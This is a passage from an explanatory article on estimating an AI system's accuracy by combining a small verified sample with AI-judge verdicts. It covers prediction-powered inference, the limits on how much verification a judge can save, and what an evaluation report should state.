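1.96 × √(variance of (verdict − truth) / sample size + variance of verdicts / size of the large set).

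An acceptance or a correct answer counts as 1, and a rejection or a wrong answer counts as 0. The verdict minus the truth is then +1 for the 63 wrong outputs that graders accepted, −1 for the five correct ones they rejected, and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.256, which gives a margin of error of 7.1 points. The 200 verified outputs alone would have given 52% with a margin of 6.9 points, so adding the 10,000 verdicts made the estimate slightly less precise.

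A later version called PPI++ fixes this by giving the verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The best weight here is about 0.47, which moves the estimate to 51.5% and makes the 200 verified outputs as informative as about 232 would be without the verdicts. Better graders would have helped far more. With the plain system from the first worked example, whose mistakes graders usually caught, 200 verified outputs would be as informative as about 590.

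*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ uses data more efficiently than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no verdicts. PPI++ was also the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, but it can't fully correct for a bad judge. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

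### How much verification can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than the optimally weighted version if all it has is a random verified sample and a pile of yes-or-no verdicts. Even with unlimited verdicts, these can multiply the value of the verified sample by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. In the example ρ is about 0.37, which gives the factor of 1.16 behind the 232.

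They also proved that this factor can't exceed two if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it grades. Suppose a new system is right on 90% of its tasks and an AI judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time. An evaluator who would need 1,000 verified outputs without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, even if the judge grades a million outputs. The judge makes more mistakes than the system does, so many of its rejections are false alarms.

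How often a judge is right is a poor guide to how much it saves. A judge that accepted every output from that system would be right 90% of the time but save nothing.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The judges tested are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the system it grades.

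The limit allows larger savings when checking the work is easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, savings can reach at most a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues note that the same limits apply to human graders such as crowdworkers.

Reusing error rates from an older system requires no new verified outputs, but it avoids the limit only by assuming that the rates haven't changed. Rankings based on an AI judge's preferences need a similar assumption. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), an evaluator can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for certain presentation styles using the judge's comparisons alone, but can use a few trusted labels to test whether a proposed correction is sound. Among 15 judges, a preference for longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the leading ones, so an evaluator has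 to test each judge for it.

### What a report should state

Every method above treats the verified answers as the truth. Lee and colleagues say that their "true accuracy" means accuracy according to human judgement. If the people verifying the 200 outputs had accepted 10 of the 96 wrong ones as correct, the estimate would have risen from 51% to 56%, and the interval would not have revealed the error. A report therefore has to explain how the verifiers knew what was correct and whether they could see the graders' verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict, which biases the labels towards that verdict.

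The report should also give both error rates, not just the net correction. That study's judge made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled, so they changed the overall rate by only 4 points. They might cancel less on another system.

Some outputs in the sample will resist verification, perhaps because the records are missing or the experts can't settle the question. Dropping them assumes that the system does as well on them as on the rest, which is unlikely if they are the hardest. The evaluator can instead recalculate the estimate twice, counting them all as wrong and then all as correct. A report on an imaginary tax assistant, using the numbers from the example, might read:

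> The assistant answered 10,220 questions drawn at random from last year's customer enquiries. We estimate that 51% of its answers were correct (95% interval 44% to 58%), using prediction-powered inference. We drew 220 answers at random and compared them with the tax authority's later rulings, without looking at the graders' verdicts. The rulings covered 200 of these answers. Graders had accepted 99 of the 104 correct ones and 63 of the 96 wrong ones. They had also accepted 16 of the 20 answers that no ruling covered. Our estimate would be 46% if all 20 were wrong and 55% if all were correct, before allowing for sampling error.

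The interval applies only to questions like last year's enquiries. If the developer retrains the assistant, someone has to draw and verify a new sample. If the report compares two assistants, it needs these figures for each and an interval for the difference between them.
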